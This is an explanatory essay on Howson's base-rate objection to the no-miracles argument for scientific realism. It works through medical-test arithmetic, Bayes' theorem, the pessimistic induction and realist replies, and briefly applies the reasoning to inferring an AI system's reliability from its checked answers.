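# The base-rate objection to the no-miracles argument, and what it means for trusting AI systems

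## What are the no-miracles argument and the base-rate fallacy?

The no-miracles argument is the best-known argument in the philosophy of science for believing that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. It holds that science predicts the world so well that its success would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson objected that this inference commits the base-rate fallacy, a mistake about probability that doctors and psychologists know from interpreting medical tests.

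### Scientific realism and its rivals

The no-miracles argument is an argument for scientific realism, the view that well-confirmed scientific theories are typically approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines unobservable things as those the unaided senses cannot detect even under favourable conditions. By this definition, a distant planet that most people never see is observable, but a proton is unobservable even though instruments can detect it.

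Realists hold that the world science investigates exists independently of anyone's mind, that statements about protons are literally true or false, not just devices for calculating instrument readings, and that scientists have come to know many of these truths. One can accept all but the last claim. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, the leading rival view, is that science aims only at theories whose predictions about observable matters are all true. According to Dieks in *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, empiricists stop there because countless hypotheses, many of which no human will ever formulate, could fit the same observations, so it seems unlikely that the one scientists happened to think of is true.

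Few realists defend every theory in the textbooks. They usually restrict the claim to theories that belong to a mature field and were not designed to fit known facts. Both conditions are vague, and many realists make them more precise by requiring a particular kind of success.

### What counts as success, and as approximate truth

A theory is successful here if it yields true predictions about what people can observe. Agreement with an observation doesn't count if the scientist used that observation to construct the theory. Musgrave gives an example in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*. A scientist guesses that one quantity, P, is a linear function of another, Q. She finds that P is 3 when Q is 0 and 10 when Q is 1, so she draws the line P = 7Q + 3. The line agrees with both measurements because she used them to draw it. Measuring P when Q is 2 would test the line. It predicts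 that P will be 17, and nothing in its construction guarantees that she will find that value.

Musgrave calls a fact novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. A fact known for centuries can therefore be novel for a theory devised last year. Realists find success surprising, and want to explain it, when the theory predicts novel facts. Musgrave allows that a theory may sometimes predict a novel fact by luck, so even this kind of success does not guarantee that the theory is true.

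Realists speak of approximate truth because they expect most of the best theories to turn out false in some detail. Some philosophers have tried to measure how far a false theory is from the whole truth, but they have not agreed on a measure despite a large technical literature. Musgrave thinks this project is a mistake and proposes the simpler idea that approximate truth is the truth of an approximation. At three minutes past four, "it is four o'clock" is false, but "it is four o'clock, give or take five minutes" is true. According to Musgrave, this is all we mean when we call the first statement approximately true.

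He treats partly successful theories similarly. Ptolemy's astronomy placed a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe, yet it correctly predicted when the outer planets would seem to move backwards across the sky. It could do so because it was right about the relative motions of the Earth, the Sun and those planets, which are also part of Copernicus's theory. Neither approach has an agreed threshold for how much of a theory must be right before the whole counts as approximately true, which makes it hard to count the true theories.

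### The argument

Hilary Putnam gave the argument its name in 1975, when he wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Most readers take this as an inference to the best explanation. In van Fraassen's example, which Musgrave uses to introduce his own account, a householder hears scratching in the wall at night, finds that the cheese has gone, and concludes that there is a mouse. Realists likewise argue that when a theory keeps predicting correctly, the best available explanation is that the theory is true, or true in the relevant part. Musgrave concludes only that it is reasonable to believe the theory, which could still turn out to be false.

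Van Fraassen denies that the success of current scientific theories needs any special explanation. Scientists discard theories that fail, much as nature eliminates badly adapted organisms, so we should expect the surviving theories to be successful. Selection accounts for the success of current theories as a group, but it does not obviously explain why a given theory predicts as well as it does, and a realist can still ask for that explanation.

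The version that matters for the base-rate objection replaces talk of explanation with talk of probability. Let T stand for "the theory is approximately true" and S for "the theory is predictively successful". The probability of S given T, written P(S | T), is the chance that an approximately true theory succeeds. The chance that a false theory succeeds anyway, P(S | not-T), is the false-success rate, or k for short. In these terms Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, sets out the core of the argument roughly as follows:

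1. If a theory is not approximately true, its success is very improbable: k is low.
2. If a theory is approximately true, its success is very probable: P(S | T) is high.
3. So if a theory is successful, it is probably approximately true: P(T | S) is high.

The best current theories are successful so, on this argument, they are probably approximately true. Dieks states the premises in their most extreme form, with P(S | T) equal to 1 and k close to zero. The third step is the inference that, because false theories hardly ever succeed, a theory that has succeeded is presumably not false. The same inference leads to serious errors in medicine, even though it sounds like common sense.

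### A disease test in whole numbers

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test for the disease detects every case, but it also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. A person chosen at random tests positive. How likely is this person to have the disease?

Suppose 1,000 people take the test, and the one who is ill tests positive. Of the 999 who are healthy, 5% also test positive, which is about 50 people. So about 51 people test positive and only 1 of them is ill, which means a person who tests positive has roughly a 2% chance of having the disease.

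Most people expect a far higher figure when they first see the problem. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues gave a version of it to a group that included physicians, house officers and students (Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues, 2014, *Medicine’s Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*). Only 18% gave the correct answer of 2%, while 45% answered 95% (Johnson and Tubau, 2015, *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*). Manrai and his colleagues repeated the question at a single hospital, where 14 of 61 respondents got it right and 95% was again the most common answer (Science News, *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*).

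The doctors' mistake is partly excusable, because the 1978 wording gave the rate of false positives but not the share of ill people the test detects. Anyone answering 2% had to assume that it detects all or nearly all of them. When the psychologists Cosmides and Tooby supplied the missing fact and put everything in whole numbers of people, 72% answered correctly. They tested a different group, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but Johnson and Tubau find broad agreement that whole-number versions help. These versions help partly because the arithmetic is easier and partly because the reader can see the ill people as a small group inside the larger group with positive results. Johnson and Tubau also warn that neglect of the base rate is not universal, since in some versions of the problem people often make the opposite mistake and give the base rate itself as their answer.

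*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) reports that many surgeons also make this error, to varying degrees, when answering clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient had a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, before a scan. The scan detected 85% of fractures but gave a false alarm for 25% of intact bones, so a positive result raised the chance of a fracture to only about 15%.

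### Bayes' theorem

The base rate is the share of a population that has some property before any test results are considered. In this example, it is 1 in 1,000. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore that share when judging what a test result shows. People who answer 95% in effect reverse a conditional probability. They know that 95% of healthy people test negative, and they infer that 95% of people who test positive are ill.

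The prior probability, or prior, of a hypothesis is its probability before a given piece of evidence is considered, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. If a person is picked at random from the population, the prior probability that they are ill is the base rate. The prior is higher for a patient who comes to the clinic with symptoms, which is why the 1978 question told respondents to assume they knew nothing about symptoms.

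Bayes' theorem, from the posthumously published work of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the rule for getting from the prior to the posterior. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio, the last fraction in the formula, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a medical test, it is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

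In the example, the test is positive for 100% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.05, or 20. The prior odds of illness are 1 to 999. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 20 to 999, a probability of just under 2%, the same as in the head count.

The formula also makes clear what is right about the intuition that a positive result is important. It multiplies the odds of illness by 20, which is strong evidence by most standards. But how far a result raises a probability and how high the probability ends up are different matters, and the encyclopedia traces the base-rate fallacy to confusing the two. With the same test and a different base rate, the same twentyfold increase ends in very different places:

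| People ill, in every 1,000 | Ill people who test positive | Healthy people who test positive | Chance that a person with a positive test is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

The popular answer of 95% is therefore correct if half the population is ill. Dyck makes the same point about a test that also misses 5% of cases. For that test, 95% is right only if exactly half the population has the disease, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the true figure is again under 2%.

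The base rate also depends on the population being tested. In 2014, news reports praised a blood test that predicted Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment with about 90% accuracy. Science News described calculations by the pharmacologist David Colquhoun, who found that if 1% of the people tested were going to develop either condition, only 8% of the positive results would be right. If doctors gave the same test only to people over 60, among whom the rate is nearer 5%, 32% of the positive results would be right.

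### From patients to theories, and to AI systems

In the scientific case, theories take the place of people, approximate truth takes the place of the disease, and predictive success takes the place of a positive test. The false-success rate k corresponds to the false-positive rate. The first two steps of the no-miracles argument establish that the likelihood ratio, P(S | T) / k, is large, but not what share of theories was approximately true to begin with. Howson objects that the third step does not follow without this base rate.

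People can make a parallel inference about artificial intelligence. Call an AI system reliable if its claims in some stated class are correct at or above a stated rate. Some of those claims are checkable, meaning that people can establish independently, and with acceptable effort, whether they are true. The rest are uncheckable. Suppose a system has been right wherever anyone was able to check. The argument is that a reliable system would very probably build up such a record, and an unreliable one would very probably have made a mistake somewhere, so the system is reliable and people may believe its uncheckable claims too. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the success of AI. It argues from the accuracy of the weather-forecasting system GraphCast that the system contains hidden structures resembling representations of the weather, whereas the inference to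 reliability concerns only whether a system's answers are correct.

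## Why might a successful theory still probably be false?

Howson's objection is that even if false theories hardly ever succeed, a successful theory may still be more likely false than true, because true theories may have been very rare to begin with.

### Howson's objection

Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, restates the objection by writing out Bayes' theorem in full:

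P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not-T) × P(not-T)]

The numerator in Bayes' theorem is the share of all theories that are both true and successful, and the denominator is the share that are successful. The realist's premises make P(S | T) high and P(S | not-T), or k, low, but they don't limit the prior, P(T). As P(T) approaches zero, the numerator does too, while the denominator approaches k. The posterior, P(T | S), can therefore be as low as one likes.

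With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the error rates of the earlier disease test, a successful theory has only about a 2% chance of being true. Dyck calculates that even if every true theory succeeds and only 1% of false ones do, a successful theory with the same prior has about a 9% chance of being true. Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, gives a more extreme medical example. A test detects every case of a disease and gives a false alarm for only 1 healthy person in 1,000, but the disease affects 1 person in a million. Someone who tests positive then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ill.

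The prior would stop mattering only if k were exactly zero, because then no false theory would ever succeed. Realists can't claim this. Worrall recalls a recipe by the statistician Harold Jeffreys for constructing false theories that fit any given set of results. Musgrave's scientist, for example, drew the line P = 7Q + 3. The curve P = 7Q + 3 + Q(Q − 1)(Q − 2) matches her line when Q is 0, 1 or 2, but at Q = 3 it gives 30 instead of 24. Multiplying the last term by any other nonzero number produces another rival, so there are infinitely many, and at most one of them is true.

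Magnus and Callender (2004) leave such artificial rivals aside in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*. These rivals are part of the general problem of why past observations are any guide to the future, which most realists do not expect the no-miracles argument to solve. The base-rate objection works even if we ignore them and accept that k is small.

### How high must the prior be?

A realist who says that a successful theory is probably true needs a posterior above one half, which means posterior odds above 1. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by P(S | T) / k. If every true theory succeeds, so that P(S | T) = 1, the condition is:

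P(T) / (1 − P(T)) > k, which is the same as P(T) > k / (1 + k)

For k = 0.05 the prior must exceed 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.048. In whole numbers, suppose that 48 theories in 1,000 are true. All 48 succeed, and so do 5% of the other 952, which is also about 48. A successful theory is then as likely to be false as true. This is the break-even prior, the lowest prior at which the evidence brings the posterior up to a chosen threshold. It rises quickly if we want to be more confident than an even chance:

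| False-success rate (k) | Prior needed for a posterior of 50% | Prior needed for 90% | Prior needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 31% | 49% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The success rate of true theories hardly affects these figures. If it drops from 100% to 95%, the break-even prior in the top left cell rises only from 4.8% to 5%.

The 5% prior that realists need may seem modest, and a more demanding test would lower it much further. Magnus and Callender mention quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged matter interact, which predicts the electron's magnetic moment to better than one part in a billion. If a false theory had only a one-in-a-billion chance of doing this, a prior of one in a billion would be enough to make the successful theory as likely to be true as false. But one in a billion is at best the chance that a number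 picked at random would match the measurement. A false theory could have a much higher chance, because it may share with the true theory whatever part produces the right answer.

Worrall's main example shows how this could happen. Augustin Fresnel held that light consists of waves in an elastic medium that fills all space. Siméon Denis Poisson deduced from this theory that a small opaque disc, lit from a single point, should have a bright spot at the centre of its shadow. Fresnel had not suspected this, and most of his peers thought it absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Physicists no longer believe the medium exists, but Worrall thinks Fresnel was still right about something deep. An anti-realist will count the theory as a false success, so the two sides will disagree about k even for the most impressive predictions.

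### A premise that contains most of the conclusion

Magnus and Callender's version of the no-miracles argument includes a premise that realists often leave unstated, that the theory in question is very likely to be successful. In their example, the probability of success, P(S), is 0.9. A true theory succeeds with probability P(S | T) = 0.95, and a false one with probability k = 0.05. The probability that a successful theory is true is then 0.997, which appears to strongly support realism.

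But these three numbers already fix the prior. All successes come either from true theories or from false ones, so:

0.9 = 0.95 × P(T) + 0.05 × (1 − P(T))

Solving this gives P(T) = 0.85 / 0.9, or about 0.94, so the prior odds that the theory is true are 17 to 1. Its success multiplies those odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, giving posterior odds of 323 to 1. Anyone who accepts the three premises is therefore committed to thinking the theory about 94% likely to be true before counting its success as evidence.

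The extra premise is that P(S) is high, where P(S) is the probability that a theory will succeed, judged before anyone knows how its tests came out. Knowing that the theory has succeeded does not justify this premise. Magnus and Callender find the same mistake in the medical case, when someone sets the probability of a positive result at 1 because the patient has tested positive. Bayes' theorem needs the probability that a member of the tested population tests positive, which is about 51 in 1,000 if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000. If true theories were as rare as the disease, only about 5% of theories would succeed, and the premise would be false.

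### Which theories should we count?

A base rate is a share of some population, so realists have to say which population they mean. They might choose all the theories that scientists in today's mature fields have ever considered. Magnus and Callender object that nobody can count these theories or even sample them fairly.

Realists might instead choose the theories that mature sciences now accept as the population. Anyone can look these up and check their record, which is excellent. But scientists accepted them largely because they were successful, so almost every theory in this population is successful, including any false ones. P(S | T) is high, as the realist wants, but so is k, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.

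Suppose a hospital ward admits only people who have tested positive. From the 1,000 people in the earlier example it admits 51, of whom 1 is ill. Since all 51 tested positive, the results can't help a doctor tell the ill patient from the other 50. To know how likely a patient is to be ill, the doctor needs to know the share of patients on the ward who are ill, which is the posterior probability the test was supposed to help find. A realist who starts from accepted theories has the same problem, because the share of successful theories that are true is what is in dispute.

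Dyck similarly argues that the premise "our best scientific theories have been successful" is little evidence that those theories are true, because a theory generally has to succeed before anyone counts it among the best. He thinks realists need the success rate of all theories scientists select for testing, including those that fail. He also warns that k may be higher among these theories than among theories in general, because scientists eliminate clearly inferior ones before testing.

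### The dilemma

Doctors often have other ways to find a base rate. They may know that everyone in a group was exposed to a contagious disease, use a slower and more expensive test, or wait for symptoms. Magnus and Callender argue that realists have nothing comparable. Nothing that happens later settles whether a theory is true, as symptoms can settle whether a patient is ill. Realists do look for further signs, such as novel predictions or the unification of separate fields. Requiring these signs makes the test more demanding and so lowers k, but realists still need to know how common true theories are.

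Magnus and Callender conclude that realists face a dilemma. If there is some way of knowing roughly what share of current theories is true, then we must already have independent grounds for thinking a theory very likely true, and the no-miracles argument is superfluous. If there is no way of knowing, realists have to assume that a significant share is true, which begs the question because this is what anti-realists dispute. Nyström makes the second point about a single theory. The two sides disagree about the probability that the theory is approximately true, so neither can simply stipulate it.

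The charge of superfluity is too strong. A doctor who knows that 10% of a group is ill still has good reason to test each member, because a positive result on the test from the earlier example raises the probability of illness to 69%. Similarly, knowing that 10% of theories are true would give far too little reason to believe any particular one, but its success could provide the remaining evidence needed. The charge holds if the only way to learn the share of true theories is to judge them one by one, since anyone able to do that would not need success as a sign of truth. It would fail if someone could estimate the share without knowing which theories are true, which Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann tried to do in 2018 using success rates.

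Another response is to treat the prior as a personal degree of belief. Dyck reports that Howson himself suggested this. With k = 0.05 and P(S | T) = 1, someone who starts by giving a theory a 20% chance of being true ends at 83%, while someone who starts at 0.1% ends at 2%. Both have reasoned correctly, and the no-miracles argument gives no basis for choosing between their starting points. Magnus and Callender accept that people might agree on reasonable priors about a particular entity before the evidence comes in, but they can't imagine how realists and anti-realists would agree on one for science as a whole. The realist Stathis Psillos rejects personal priors because the argument is meant to be objective, but he admits that he cannot supply a base rate. Howson in 2013 treated this as conceding defeat.

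### The same fault in the pessimistic induction

The best-known argument against realism is the pessimistic induction: many successful theories turned out to be false, so today's successful theories are probably false too. A common example is caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. Larry Laudan, who gave the argument its standard form in 1981, claimed that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to real things, one could find half a dozen whose central terms we think do not. Magnus and Callender convert this ratio into a probability of 6/7 that a successful past theory was false.

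In 2001 Peter Lewis argued that this inference also ignores the base rate. Successful false theories may outnumber successful true ones simply because there were so many false theories to begin with. According to Lewis, in a passage quoted by Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, a realist can read Laudan's cases "merely as evidence of the scarcity of true theories in the past". Some invented numbers show how this would work. In both rows of the table every true theory succeeds and 5% of false ones do:

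| Period | True theories, in every 1,000 | True theories that succeed | False theories that succeed | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 8 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| Present | 500 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

The past row reproduces Laudan's ratio of about six false successful theories to one true one. In the present row, most successful theories are true, as realists claim, even though success is an equally good test of truth in both periods. To extend Laudan's result to the present, the anti-realist must assume that true theories are about as rare now as they used to be. Magnus and Callender compare this to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and drawing only from the second. Even a perfectly random draw is evidence about the first urn only if both contain the same mixture. Realists will insist that true theories have become more common, but neither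 side can measure how common they are.

Lewis proposed a better historical test, in which historians would estimate k directly by taking a random sample of theories known to be false and finding out how many were successful. Saatsi doubts that historians could draw such a sample, because nobody has said what belongs in it. It might contain only the proposals of eminent scientists, or every proposal in every journal. Magnus and Callender have a similar worry about counting past theories. They ask, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were.

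The choice of sample can also change k without changing the chance that a successful theory is true. Suppose that 10 true theories and 100 false ones succeeded, while 900 false ones failed. Then k, the share of false theories that succeed, is 10%, and about 1% of all theories are true. If a historian adds 9,000 forgotten false theories that failed, k drops to 1%, which makes success look like a much better test of truth. But the share of true theories also drops, to about 0.1%, and the chance that a successful theory is true remains 10 in 110, or 9%. A realist therefore can't infer much from a low k unless the base rate comes from the same population.

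Saatsi also thinks that Lewis has misunderstood what is at stake. Lewis reads Laudan as assuming the realist's link between success and truth in order to derive a contradiction from it. If success is a reliable sign of truth, most current successful theories are true, so the past theories that conflict with them are false. But many of those past theories were also successful, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. Lewis replies that a test is reliable as long as its error rates are low. Saatsi answers that realists want success to indicate truth in every period, however many failed theories there are at the time.

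Saatsi's answer identifies a problem with Lewis's defence. If Laudan's ratio is right, we can say without knowing any base rate that a person who believed a successful theory in the past was probably wrong. A realist who attributes such errors to the scarcity of true theories concedes that success was not enough to make a theory probable then, and must explain why it is enough now. Laudan's ratio can be challenged, however. Worrall counts only genuine predictions as successes, and he thinks only one theory on Laudan's list, the wave theory of light, meets that standard.

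Magnus and Callender argue that the debate never ends because the base rate is missing. Anti-realists collect successful theories that were false, and realists respond with stricter definitions of success that would exclude those theories. Neither activity shows how common true theories are, and without an agreed figure, each side can choose one that suits it.

### What success still shows

Success is still evidence for a theory, just as a positive test is still evidence of illness. Magnus and Callender accept this, but note that realists want a probability close to 1, or at least above one half. They still conclude that the main considerations for and against realism "come to naught". That is harsher than their own arithmetic supports, because a positive result in their disease example multiplies the odds of illness by 20.

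A test can be useful even when most of its positive results are wrong. If doctors quarantine only the people who test positive, they inconvenience 50 healthy people, whereas quarantining all 1,000 would inconvenience 999. They can also give an expensive second test to 51 people instead of 1,000. Similarly, success could help scientists decide which theories deserve further work, even if most successful theories are false.

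Magnus and Callender think that realists can do better with "retail" arguments about particular things, such as atoms or neutrinos, than with "wholesale" arguments about mature science as a whole. Some retail arguments involve no statistics about theories, and when one does need a base rate, scientists can often measure it. When physicists searched for the W⁻ particle, which electroweak theory requires, they observed events with the predicted mass and momentum. Other collisions could have produced similar events, and if they often did, the observations would have been weak evidence for the particle. But physicists had already tested their theories of those other collisions independently, so they could calculate how often such events should occur.

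## Does the objection misdescribe the realists' argument?

Few realists dispute Howson's arithmetic, but many deny that it applies to the no-miracles argument. Some say the argument was never about probability, and others say Howson considered the wrong theories or wrongly treated them as picked at random. These replies correct some of what he and his followers said, but they do not show how common true theories are.

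### An intuition instead of a calculation

Worrall agrees that the probabilistic version of the argument is a fallacy, but he thinks nobody should have taken that version seriously, a view he still held in *Miracles and structural realism* (2012). In his opinion, sensible realists argue about one theory at a time, and he can't see what population the base rate would describe when only one theory is at issue. To treat Fresnel's wave theory of light like a patient, one would have to imagine drawing it at random from an urn full of theories.

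The urn might contain every possible rival to the wave theory, but there are infinitely many, and there is no good reason to weight them equally. Or it might contain only the rivals physicists took seriously at the time, which in practice meant only the particle theory of light. With the usual background assumptions, the particle theory implied that the disc's shadow would have no bright spot. If it were the only alternative, Arago's experiment would have proved the wave theory outright, whatever its prior probability. Worrall regards this result as useless to realists, because their real worry is a theory nobody has thought of yet, which also predicts the spot but contradicts Fresnel's account of light.

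Worrall therefore falls back on intuition. He finds it very implausible that a theory completely wrong about light could predict something as odd as the spot, so he thinks we should believe the theory is roughly right until someone gives us a reason not to. He points out that scientists rely on similar intuitions elsewhere. Kepler found that the planetary positions Tycho Brahe had recorded lay on an ellipse. As Henri Poincaré remarked, Kepler never supposed that Tycho had looked at the sky only when the planet happened to be crossing that curve. Anti-realists accept Kepler's generalisation too, so Worrall thinks they already rely on the reasoning they reject for unobservable things.

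Magnus and Callender suggest that the appeal of the no-miracles argument may be just another instance of the base-rate fallacy, which educated people commit easily. Worrall replies that he knows the fallacy well and still feels the pull of the argument. This is a weak defence, because knowing about a mistake doesn't always make it less compelling. People who have measured the two equal lines in an optical illusion still see them as unequal.

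Worrall's discussion of Kepler also suggests that the intuition includes a prior. He notes that Poincaré's argument depends on the simplicity of Kepler's law, and that this simplicity serves roughly as a premise that the law was reasonably probable beforehand. A complicated curve through the same points would not have persuaded anyone. If the intuition about Fresnel's theory works the same way, it assumes a prior that favours the realist rather than doing without one.

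In *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, Howson (2013) insisted that probability is the natural way to represent the argument, because the word "miracle" already suggests an event that would otherwise be extremely improbable. In *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, Devitt objects that dictionaries tend to define a miracle first as an event that no natural law can explain. He thinks realists meant that only realism can explain the success of science.

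Devitt may be right about what realists meant. But he accepts that their argument implies that a successful, well-established theory is very likely to be true. Bayes' theorem applies to that claim even if a realist reached it without mentioning probability, and if the prior is low enough, the claim is false.

### The taxi witness

Stathis Psillos accepts that he can't supply a base rate but thinks people are sometimes right to ignore one. His *Thinking About the Ultimate Argument for Realism* (2003) defends the no-miracles argument against Howson and Musgrave. Dyck examines three kinds of case that Psillos presented in 2009, all based on a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

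A taxi hits someone at night and drives away. In this city 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests in similar light show that she identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. In 100 such accidents, 85 would involve green taxis and 15 would involve blue ones. The witness would correctly report blue in 12 of the 15 cases and wrongly report it in 17 of the 85. Only 12 of her 29 reports of a blue taxi, or 41%, would be right, so the taxi was more likely green. Most people put the chance that it was blue at 80%.

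Psillos points out that the witness probably knows most of the city's taxis are green. She may therefore say "blue" only when she is sure, which would make her more accurate on the street than in a test where she expects equal numbers of each colour. Scientists who suspect that true theories are rare will be similarly cautious, so Psillos thinks we should trust them when they call a theory true. Dyck agrees that caution could make the witness more accurate. If she never missed a blue taxi and mistook only 5% of green ones for blue, her reports of blue would be right 78% of the time. But we can calculate this only because we know that 15% of the taxis are blue. Caution among scientists lowers the false-success rate, k, but a low k doesn't show that a successful theory is probably true unless we also have a base rate.

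Psillos also argues that a base rate matters only if it helps to explain what happened. He infers this from a second version of Tversky and Kahneman's taxi problem, in which the city had equal numbers of green and blue taxis but green ones caused 85% of the accidents. People now took the 85% into account, apparently because it suggested that green taxis were more dangerous. The falsity of a theory doesn't explain its success, so Psillos thinks the large number of false theories is irrelevant.

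Dyck applies this to a case where 99% of true theories and 0.5% of false ones succeed. If 10% of all theories are true, a successful theory has a 96% chance of being true. If only 0.1% are true, it has a 17% chance. Psillos would let us accept the theory in both cases, since the 17% is low because true theories are rare, not because the theory is flawed.

Dyck objects that Psillos has taken a finding about how people reason as a guide to how they should reason. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought that both kinds of base rate ought to have roughly the same effect. Psillos's rule also can't be right, whatever theory of explanation we accept, because it would lead doctors to misdiagnose patients. Having a disease explains a positive test and being healthy doesn't, so by his rule doctors could ignore the number of healthy people and treat everyone who tests positive for a rare disease as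 ill. In the earlier example, they would be wrong about 50 people out of 51.

Psillos's last case concerns fairness. Suppose the same kind of accident happens many times, the witness always says "blue", and the courts apply Bayes' theorem. The company with the green taxis would have to pay every time, although its taxis caused only 59% of these accidents. Psillos thinks that scientists who rejected every successful theory because true theories are rare would be similarly unjust to those theories. Dyck replies that if the courts ignored the base rate, the company with the blue taxis would always have to pay, although its taxis caused only 41% of the accidents. Besides, a theory can't suffer an injustice. The scientists who proposed it might be hurt if people stopped believing it, but that would equally be a reason not to publish evidence against it.

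### The best explanation

Realists could abandon probability more thoroughly and rely on inference to the best explanation. Devitt observes that realists usually present the argument this way, and Dyck notes that Howson never considers this version.

To apply this inference, realists need a way to rank explanations. They usually cite virtues such as simplicity and unity. Worrall, who is sympathetic, admits that nobody has given a clear general definition of unity or an independent reason to think that unified theories are more likely to be true. Realists often reply that scientists rely on these virtues and have succeeded by doing so. Dyck points out that this reply assumes the explanations scientists chose were true, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

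Even a precise ranking would leave realists with a difficult choice. If their rule for believing the best explanation sometimes conflicts with Bayes' theorem, someone could offer them a series of bets over time that each seem fair when they accept them but together guarantee a loss (a diachronic Dutch book). If the rule agrees with Bayes' theorem, the merits of an explanation have to enter through the prior. Worrall has suggested that a theory's simplicity or unity should give it a reasonably high prior, but Dyck doubts that realists could justify this in a way anti-realists would accept.

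Everyday inferences to the best explanation also depend on base rates. Someone who hears scratching and finds the cheese gone is right to suspect a mouse partly because mice often live in houses. An escaped lemur would explain the noise and the missing cheese equally well, but hardly anyone would infer a lemur. Realists who model their argument on the mouse inference would need some reason to think that true theories are also fairly common.

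Dyck also points out that a realist who insists that only truth can explain success can't use Lewis's reply to the pessimistic induction. That reply explains the success of past false theories by how many of them there were. Without it, the realist has more trouble with Laudan's list.

### Can people neglect a number nobody knows?

*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), a conference paper, defends realists on different grounds. People generally commit the fallacy only if they have access to the base rate and fail to use it. The doctors in the 1978 study were told that 1 person in 1,000 was ill, but realists have no such figure for the share of theories that are true, so on this view they have not neglected anything.

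This seems fair as a description of the realist's conduct, but it does not answer Howson's main charge, which was that the realist's conclusion does not follow from the premises. That charge holds whether or not anyone could have known the base rate. Suppose doctors test a patient for a newly discovered disease, and nobody yet knows how common it is. The test detects every case and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If the patient tests positive, a doctor who tells her that she is 95% likely to be ill has not ignored any available figure. But the doctor has no grounds for saying 95%, because the true figure could be 2% or 99%, depending on how common the disease is.

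A defender could reply that this standard is too strict, since it might prevent us from ever discovering a base rate. Doctors learn how common a disease is by giving people imperfect tests, and they could never begin if they needed the base rate before a test could tell them anything. But doctors also have other ways to learn the rate, and Magnus and Callender argued that realists do not. The difficulty is therefore particular to realism and doesn't apply to base rates in general.

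According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, the exchange leads to "a legitimate concern" about the argument, which the paper's new version of the argument is meant to avoid.

### Well-established theories and three-star chefs

Devitt complains more specifically that Howson and his followers chose the wrong population. Devitt's realist believes only that most *well-established* theories are approximately true, meaning theories that scientists have tested thoroughly and now accept by consensus. Realists don't claim that theories in general, or even successful theories, are likely to be true. Scientists have many theories they don't believe, including speculative ones and ones they know to be false but find useful for prediction. Atomic theory wasn't well established in the nineteenth century, when many scientists treated atoms as a useful fiction, but it was after the work of Einstein and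 Perrin early in the twentieth.

Devitt used the comparison with medical tests against the no-miracles argument in talks at eight places before changing his mind in May 2015. He now thinks the comparison fails once we consider only well-established theories. Only successful theories become well established, so the false-success rate within this group is 100%, and the argument doesn't depend on a low k. The base rate within the group is the share of well-established theories that are true. Realists are arguing about that share, so they can hardly be accused of neglecting it.

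Devitt compares these theories to chefs at three-Michelin-star restaurants. Suppose someone claims that most of these chefs trained at one of a few premier cooking schools, because this best explains their success. All three-star chefs are successful, wherever they trained, so their success can't distinguish those who attended these schools from those who didn't. Nobody would accuse this person of ignoring how many ordinary chefs attended the same schools. He thinks we should not accuse realists of a similar mistake.

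I think the accusation would be justified in both cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 10,000 chefs attended the premier schools, and that 10% of those 200 earn three stars, compared with 1% of the other 9,800. Then 20 three-star chefs come from the premier schools and 98 from elsewhere. Attending a premier school makes a chef ten times as likely to earn three stars, but only 17% of three-star chefs attended one. If 5,000 of the chefs had attended, the share would be 91% at the same success rates. So whether premier training accounts for *most* three-star chefs depends on how common that training is among all chefs, which Devitt calls irrelevant.

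Likewise, whether most well-established theories are true depends on how common true theories were among all those that might have become well established. Restricting the argument to well-established theories replaces predictive success with a harder test, but it does not remove the base rate.

The harder test does help realists. A false theory is less likely to survive years of testing and win general acceptance than to make a few correct predictions, so the likelihood ratio should be larger. Devitt is also right that realists aren't biased just because they limit their claim to theories that scientists accept. But we can't look up which theories are true, whereas Devitt points out that we can read three-star chefs' résumés to find out which of them attended the premier schools.

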